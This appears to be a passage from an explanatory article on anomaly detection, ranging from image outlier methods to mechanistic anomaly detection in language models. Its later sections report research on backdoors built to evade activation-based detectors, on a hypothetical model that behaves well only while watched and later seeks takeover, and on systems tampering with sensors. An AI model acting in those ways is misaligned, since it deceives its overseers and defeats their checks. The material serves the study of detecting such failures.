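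Deecke and colleagues tested their method by treating nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly. They measured average precision, which averages the share of flags that are correct as the threshold falls. A network that started from random weights scored 60.3%, one that started from pretrained weights scored 64.9%, and adding the penalty raised this to 74.6%. With the penalty, the AUROC was 95.1%, compared with 71.7% for an earlier detector that measured distances between fixed pretrained features. But they had also trained their network on CIFAR-100 images as examples of what to reject, so the difference isn't due to the penalty alone.

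Pretraining adds an assumption about which differences matter. ImageNet's labels distinguish objects by category, so features learned from them might suit the packer better than the paint inspector by default. This default may be sensible, since many users care about categories, but the red cups did not determine it.

### Training on known outliers

Outlier exposure gives the detector examples of things to reject. In the standard version for a classifier, the network learns to classify normal images correctly and to give every class the same probability on the outliers. With ten classes, the target for each outlier is therefore 10% for every class. The outliers are usually a large collection of other images, which may not resemble the anomalies the detector will face. (Other methods make synthetic anomalies from the normal data.)

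The choice of outlier collection can make a large difference. Deecke and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. A standard detector without outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 64.8%. The corresponding method with outlier exposure reached only 70.2% when the outliers were house numbers, but 96.3% when they were CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-100 has none of the CIFAR-10 categories, but it has similar photographs of everyday objects and animals. Deecke and colleagues' own method, which also keeps the network close to its pretrained weights, reached 79.8% with house numbers and 99.1% with CIFAR-100, so pretraining partly compensated for the less suitable outliers.

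Li and colleagues show the same dependence on a smaller scale. They trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. The anomalies it missed therefore included those most similar to the normal data.

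Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved detection of new categories on most tests, though not on handwritten digits. But it also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered or unfamiliar photographs of familiar categories. The network had learned to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of images, including some it would otherwise have classified correctly.

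Fort and colleagues obtained better results with far fewer outliers by taking them from the anomaly classes themselves. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised the AUROC from 96% to 98.7%, and ten images per class raised it to 99.5%. When they gave CLIP only the names of the anomaly classes and no anomalous images, it reached 94.8%. A short list of names can therefore supply much of the missing knowledge, but only if the user already knows which classes to list.

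### A few labelled anomalies

Factories and hospitals often have a few examples of past defects or diseases. In the ten-feature example, there are 1,024 possibilities for which features matter. A labelled anomaly that differs from normal inputs in a single feature shows that this feature matters, which leaves 512 possibilities. If it differs in three features, we learn only that at least one of them matters, which rules out 128 possibilities.

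A detector trained on a few anomalies may also learn to recognise those and miss others. *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2022) presents a method called DRA, designed to reduce this risk. DRA gives each image separate scores for resemblance to the labelled anomalies, for resemblance to artificial ones, and for unusual differences from the average features of a few normal images. It adds these three scores and subtracts a fourth for overall normality.

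Their strictest test takes all the labelled anomalies from one class and removes that class from the test set, so every test anomaly belongs to a class absent from training. Zhu, Ding and colleagues repeated this test with AHL, an extension of DRA, in *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*. AHL splits the normal images into groups and combines them with different labelled and artificial anomalies to create several practice tasks. It then adjusts the detector based on its performance on groups and anomalies left out of each task.

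The table gives AUROCs on unseen anomaly classes. KDAD trains on normal images only, while the other three methods use ten labelled anomalies. DevNet is an earlier method that learns directly from the labelled anomalies. The KDAD figures come from Ding and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhu and colleagues.

| Images | KDAD | DevNet | DRA | AHL with DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 77.9% | 85.3% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
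| Metal nuts | 73.4% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Fabric | 58.0% | 68.5% | 73.3% | 74.7% |
| Solar cells | 73.7% | 72.2% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| Mars rover photographs | 64.4% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 72.1% |
| Endoscopy | 40.3% | 82.7% | 82.2% | 85.4% |

Labelled anomalies from one class often helped detect anomalies from other classes. The benefit was clearest on the endoscopy images, where KDAD, which uses no labelled anomalies, did worse than chance and rated diseased tissue as more normal than healthy tissue. But on the solar cells and the Mars photographs, DevNet did worse with ten labelled anomalies than KDAD did with none. With a single labelled anomaly, DevNet's AUROC on the Mars photographs was only 51.9%.

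KDAD isn't the strongest detector that trains on normal data alone. Zhu and colleagues also compared AHL with PatchCore, another such detector, and concluded that AHL substantially outperforms it. AHL scores higher on six of the eight datasets with results for both, but PatchCore scores higher on solar cells (91.6% to 85.0%) and MVTec AD (99.2% to 97.0%).

In this comparison, AHL's ten examples came from all the anomaly classes, so the test included classes it had seen. Three of the six datasets on which it won have only one anomaly class, so they contain no unseen class to detect. On the fabric and the Mars photographs, AHL's AUROCs for unseen classes alone are 74.7% and 72.1%, below PatchCore's overall figures of 78.3% and 80.9%. The test sets aren't identical, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of AHL's advantage on those two datasets comes from recognising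 familiar kinds of anomaly. On endoscopy images, however, AHL's 85.4% for unseen classes is far above PatchCore's 49.4%.

### When pretraining has already included the anomalies

A test anomaly may be absent from the operator's normal data but familiar to the model from pretraining. Li and colleagues found evidence that this matters when they compared 54 classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, scoring each image by the classifier's highest class probability. Classifiers that were more accurate on normal images generally detected anomalies better too. But among the most accurate classifiers, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a sharply higher AUROC than others of about the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, so these networks had probably trained on the test categories, and perhaps on the same images.

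Fort and colleagues' result is open to the same doubt. ImageNet-21k includes many kinds of dog, ship and truck, all of which are CIFAR-10 categories. The network had therefore already learned to recognise dogs and didn't have to infer from CIFAR-100 what they might look like.

Such a detector can still be useful. For the BugID stream survey, a network pretrained on all 1,200 or so species of American freshwater insect could be very good at flagging those outside the 54 classes. Its success would show that it can recognise known species outside those classes, but would be only weak evidence that it can flag a species missing from both the pretraining data and the 54 classes. A claim to detect anything unknown would need evidence from species missing from both.

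Overlap between the test anomalies and the classes a detector is supposed to accept has the opposite effect and lowers the detector's score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* found that one benchmark of near anomalies counted a class from the detector's training data as anomalous, so it penalized detectors for correctly accepting those images. Correcting the test raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

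A tester could measure how much a detector gains from having the anomalies in its pretraining data by pretraining two networks that differ only in whether that data includes the test categories. The comparison by Li and colleagues doesn't isolate this effect, because their 54 classifiers also differed in design and training method. For a network pretrained on internet-scale data, removing a category would mean finding every picture of it, including unlabeled ones. An operator who can't do this could instead test with anomalies that are unlikely to be in the pretraining data, such as defects in a product that didn't exist when the data was collected.

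## Detecting unusual computation inside language models

A detector trained on photographs of red cups can treat a shoe as outside its training distribution. This is hard to do with a large language model, which has trained on so much of the web that few requests are clearly outside. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) says that such broad training has blurred the boundary. A request inside the training distribution isn't necessarily harmless either, since the web contains scams.

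Some researchers therefore choose a set of trusted inputs, on which they are satisfied with the model's behaviour, and define normality by the model's activations on those inputs, which are the numbers that each layer computes. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), for example, finds the direction in which activations vary most across safe prompts and scores a new prompt from the angle between its activations and that direction. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at how activations change from one layer to the next. It divides each coordinate's departure from the average change by the usual spread, so a small departure counts heavily in coordinates where the change normally hardly varies.

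### The diamond in the vault

These scores can show that a model's activity is unusual, but not that the unusual activity caused its output. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set the more ambitious goal of judging the cause, and called it mechanistic anomaly detection. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a diamond in a vault, with a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows beyond the readings it predicts.) The proposal has three steps:

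1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and these inputs, of why the model predicts such images.
3. When the model predicts the same appearance for a new input, check whether the explanation covers that prediction, and flag it if not.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the image doesn't change. Normally the image stays the same because the cameras are filming a diamond that hasn't moved, but now it stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If the model has worked out that the swap will happen, it should compute its prediction differently, and the explanation from step 2 should fail.

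An ordinary detector flags unusual inputs, whereas this one flags outputs that have unusual causes. ARC points out that a model can behave abnormally on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier. A model adding two numbers larger than any in its training data may still use its usual method. Conversely, a model with a backdoor has been trained to respond in a special way to a trigger, which could be an everyday phrase. A prompt containing that phrase is routine for a clean model, but in the backdoored model it activates a mechanism that other prompts don't. Examining inputs alone therefore can't show whether a prompt leads to an anomaly, because that also depends on the model.

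ARC hopes that the same method would catch a model that behaves well in training only because it expects to be corrected otherwise, and acts differently once it judges that it can get away with it. The operator could then shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC concedes that this may not be enough in some high-stakes settings, where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or nobody can adequately supervise the model on that case.

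Real behaviour has many causes, so the method also needs a rule for deciding which of them count as normal. ARC suggests bounding the share ε of trusted cases that could have a bad cause. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases is then a candidate for the complete set of good ones. The method flags a new prediction if some candidate set fails to explain it. Suppose that the diamond appears safe in the trusted data for these reasons:

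- nobody tried to take it (95%)
- a guard turned a robber away (4.4%)
- a cleaner moved it and put it back (0.5%)
- a faulty camera repeated an old picture (0.1%)

With ε at 1%, the method flags both the cleaner and the faulty camera, because a set that omits them still accounts for 99.4% of cases. With ε at 0.2%, it flags only the faulty camera, but the operator must then be sure that bad causes make up less than 0.2% of the trusted data. If normal behaviour has many causes, each rarer than ε, the method flags all of them.

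This is a plan for an algorithm, and when ARC proposed it, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of its central concept, "explanation". ARC wanted something weaker than a proof, and it accepted that finding explanations for a large network might be impossible.

### "Quirky" language models

Experiments so far have used simpler substitutes for an explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions a character with one kind of name, such as Alice, and to use a fallible rule of thumb when the character has the other kind of name, such as Bob. The detector has to tell when the model is using the rule of thumb.

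The trusted set contains only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test set contains hard questions with Alice-like and Bob-like names, none of which occur in the trusted set. An earlier version used only the names "Alice" and "Bob". EleutherAI, the research group that ran both studies, reports that detectors averaged an AUROC of 95% on that version. But a detector could get a perfect score by checking for the word "Alice". Detection became harder on most tasks with more names.

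Johnston and colleagues tested two settings. In the online setting, the detector has only the trusted data and must catch Bob's method the first time it appears. In the offline setting, it also has the unlabelled test inputs, similar to the unlabelled deployment sample that Liu and colleagues use. Some detectors measured how far a prompt's activations were from the trusted ones, for example by Mahalanobis distance. Others used attribution, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if one part of the network had its average activity instead. Attribution is closer to ARC's question because it concerns what the output depends on.

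In the online setting, average AUROCs ranged from 51% to 85% on Mistral and from 58% to 76% on Llama. The Mahalanobis distance between activations averaged 82% on Mistral and 74% on Llama. The best offline detector, which gives weight to directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted ones, averaged 94% on Mistral and 79% on Llama. AUROCs differed widely between tasks. The table gives the average and the best AUROC among the detectors on four tasks.

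| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 100% | 92.1% | 100% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |

No detector was effective across all models and tasks. The best scores also overstate how well detection would work without labelled anomalies, which are needed to choose the best detector and layer. Llama's low scores on some other tasks are weak evidence about the detectors because it had not learned to switch methods there, though it had for populations and sentiment.

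Some of the failures may come from a harmless difference between the easy and hard normal questions. In the population task, the correct answer was always "true" for the easy ones and never "true" for the hard ones. Detectors worked despite this difference on Mistral but not on Llama. A set of science questions had almost the same imbalance, and even the best detector on Mistral reached only 64% on it.

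On some questions, Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer, so the output doesn't show which method the model used. The best offline detector on Mistral still had an average AUROC of 93% on these questions. A detector of unusual causes should do well here, but this one may partly be responding to the kind of name. Detectors also did well on one arithmetic task where the name made little difference to how Mistral answered.

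Combining several detectors may not help much, because scores based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 or more between some pairs. Scores based on attribution were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve performance.

### Backdoors and shared weights

An adversary can also evade activation-based detectors by making harmful behaviour produce normal-looking activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a new output depends on the same weights as trusted outputs, without using activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records how well the model still fits each trusted example and how strongly it still favours its original answer to the new input.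 If these two measures rise and fall together, the outputs probably share a mechanism. The score is the average correlation across the trusted examples, and a low score marks an anomaly.

Suppose an image classifier has a backdoor that makes it label any picture with a checkerboard patch an airplane. Changes that disturb its recognition of wings affect all pictures of real airplanes together, but have little effect on a picture labeled an airplane because of the patch.

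Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 98% for several types of backdoor in language models, including models built to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. They describe their evidence on other kinds of anomaly as preliminary. They argue on theoretical grounds that a hidden mechanism must rely on weights that can change without affecting trusted behaviour, because otherwise ordinary testing would expose it. This argument fits a planted backdoor but may not fit ARC's model that behaves well for strategic reasons, because that model's good and bad behaviour use many of the same parts.

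*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a collection of harmless texts. These texts don't contain the trigger, so the second model has no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour. A large difference between the two models' activations then indicates that the suspect model is doing something the harmless texts did not require. But a model with no hidden behaviour might also do something new on a kind of harmless text missing from the collection.

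### Keeping a model within a domain

For some purposes, flagging anything new is exactly what the operator wants. A bank that deploys a language model to answer questions about accounts may want it to turn away questions about chemistry, harmful or not. Shaheen and Mendelson detect such out-of-domain text from the way a model's internal features follow one another, using only in-domain examples:

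1. Run each text through the model and convert every layer's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations using a few active features out of a long list. People can often label these features in words, such as "business acquisitions".
2. Average over the text, discard features that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest in each layer.
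3. Count how often feature i in one layer occurs with feature j in the next, and use the counts to estimate a transition probability p(j | i).
4. Score a new text by the average of −log p(j | i) over its pairs of active features in adjacent layers.

The score is the surprisal of steps inside the model, not of the text. A simpler version only checked whether combinations of features had occurred before. Its average AUROC rose from 84% to 92% when it checked pairs of features across two layers instead of single features. Checking across three layers gave no further gain.

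The table shows results for the full method and for a density ratio, which compares a text's probability under the original model with its probability under a copy fine-tuned on in-domain text. Both methods ran on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

| In-domain text, and what to reject | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; film reviews | 91.7% | 95.4% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
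| One news topic; three others (average) | 92.0% | 85.3% | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| Five kinds of voice command; two others | 97.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 150 kinds of request; any other | 73.9% | 83.6% | 86.6% | 84.9% |

The transition method is clearly better on news topics, where the texts to reject resemble the normal ones in style, but worse on film reviews, which differ more obviously. Even on news, catching 95% of articles on other topics with the smaller model meant flagging 3% to 51% of in-domain articles, depending on the topic. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the poor result on 150 kinds of request to features that are too coarse. Many different requests activate overlapping sets of features, so the transitions don't separate them.

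Some apparent misses may be labeling errors. When the domain was business articles, the science and technology articles that scored as most normal were mostly about company earnings, such as a report that the computer maker Gateway had a smaller quarterly loss. Whether a business assistant should accept that article depends on what the operator wants.

### Harmless novelty

An operator who wants to catch only harmful behaviour has a harder problem, because harmless behaviour can have new causes too. ARC itself raises this objection. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data. Later a robber appears, and an AI system guarding the vault stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason absent from the trusted data, so the method may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

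Daniel Filan pressed Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, on this point in a 2023 interview. Xu considered a system whose training covers only 40 days, and which checks the date and behaves well until day 50. In training the check always gives the same result, so an explanation of the good behaviour has to rely on that result, and the explanation fails on day 50. But Xu acknowledged that the same reasoning would flag a harmless system the first time it encountered a new year.

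A broader definition of "mechanism" would reduce such false alarms, since a system that learns chess could then count as applying its usual general reasoning to a new problem. Filan objected that under a definition this broad, a system that has always been waiting for a chance to take over would also count as doing what it always did when it finally acts. Xu did not have a definition broad enough to include learning chess but narrow enough to exclude the takeover.

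*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless inputs in Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's normal data reduced this to 7.6%, and its overall detection of misbehaviour stayed about as high. This supports one reply to the objection, that operators can check what the detector flags and add the harmless cases to its normal data. ARC also suggests that for some purposes it is enough to flag unfamiliar situations and supervise them closely.

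The remedy works best when people can easily recognise a harmless case and one correction covers many others, as with a language. It is less useful when a system defends the vault in a way that nobody understands. It also does not help with anomalies that a detector misses. The best detectors in the same study caught very few cases on some difficult tests, including insecure code and deception in the use of software tools.

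Another reply is to restrict what needs a normal explanation. Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but accepts any reason for its being in the vault. He therefore adds a second sensor that weighs the diamond. Suppose that each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the readings were independent, both sensors would report one 25% of the time, but in the trusted data both do so 50% of the time, because the diamond itself causes both readings. The method would then check whether the two sensors agree for this usual reason. They still do after a clever defence, since the diamond is still there. If a robber has tampered with each sensor separately, they agree because of two simultaneous faults, which are so rare in the trusted data that an explanation of normal behaviour can leave them out. The method would therefore flag the tampering and accept the defence. ARC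 considers this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but had mostly set it aside until it knew how explanations would work.

### Rare failures under familiar conditions

The objection about novelty is weaker if the distribution of inputs doesn't change. Xu separates this in-distribution problem from the general one. Suppose a system handles an endless stream of inputs from one distribution and does something disastrous on one in a trillion of them. Testing is unlikely to reveal the failure. But if a million trusted examples contain no disasters, the operator can flag every mechanism that is absent from them, and may therefore catch the failure when it first occurs.

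This is the closed-world assumption in its usual machine-learning sense. An ordinary anomaly detector would have nothing to find under this assumption, but here there is still something to detect because the anomaly is in the model's computation rather than in the input's source.

Xu estimates that the false-alarm rate would be on the order of one in a million with a million examples. A simple model supports this if harmless mechanisms are few. Suppose that each input uses one mechanism, and that a particular harmless one has probability p. The chance that n trusted examples all lack it and the next input uses it is

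p(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is never more than about 1/(2.7n), or one in 2.7 million when n is a million. But the chances add up over mechanisms. With 10,000 rare harmless mechanisms, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.37%. More trusted data would lower it, provided that the operator can make sure the additional examples are clean.

Detection is still guaranteed only if the failure has a mechanism that the detector can recognise as new. The experiments with quirky models don't measure how well this easier version works, because their test questions were deliberately harder than the trusted ones.

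### Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

Even a perfect definition of "mechanism" might not lead to a usable detector. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this concern with the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test if, for a randomly chosen smaller number a, dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a. Every prime passes, but so do the rare Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which are not prime. Carmichael numbers pass because of a series of coincidences. For 561, subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

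Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass for different reasons, but the calculation doesn't show which reason applies. Someone who used only this test to search for a prime with an unusual property might end up with a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI system that searches for actions after which the cameras show happy people might choose one that corrupts the cameras, even though its predictions contain no usable sign of the difference.

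Better tests for primes exist, so these mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently, and ARC knew of no case where that is impossible. But the better tests are more complicated, and mathematicians found them long after the Fermat test. A network could similarly learn to predict sensor readings without anyone having an efficient way to detect tampering. In the analysis, an ARC researcher estimated a chance of about 20% that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

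If no such version holds, no efficient procedure could separate the two cases however well people understood the model, so human-readable explanations of the network would not help either. ARC's argument concerns the worst case, and ARC accepts that practical methods might still work for a long time, perhaps even for systems well beyond human ability. One fallback is to install so many different sensors that deceiving them all is harder than protecting the diamond. ARC is uneasy about relying on this, because the most capable systems might still be disposed to tamper with the sensors, and only the difficulty would stop them.
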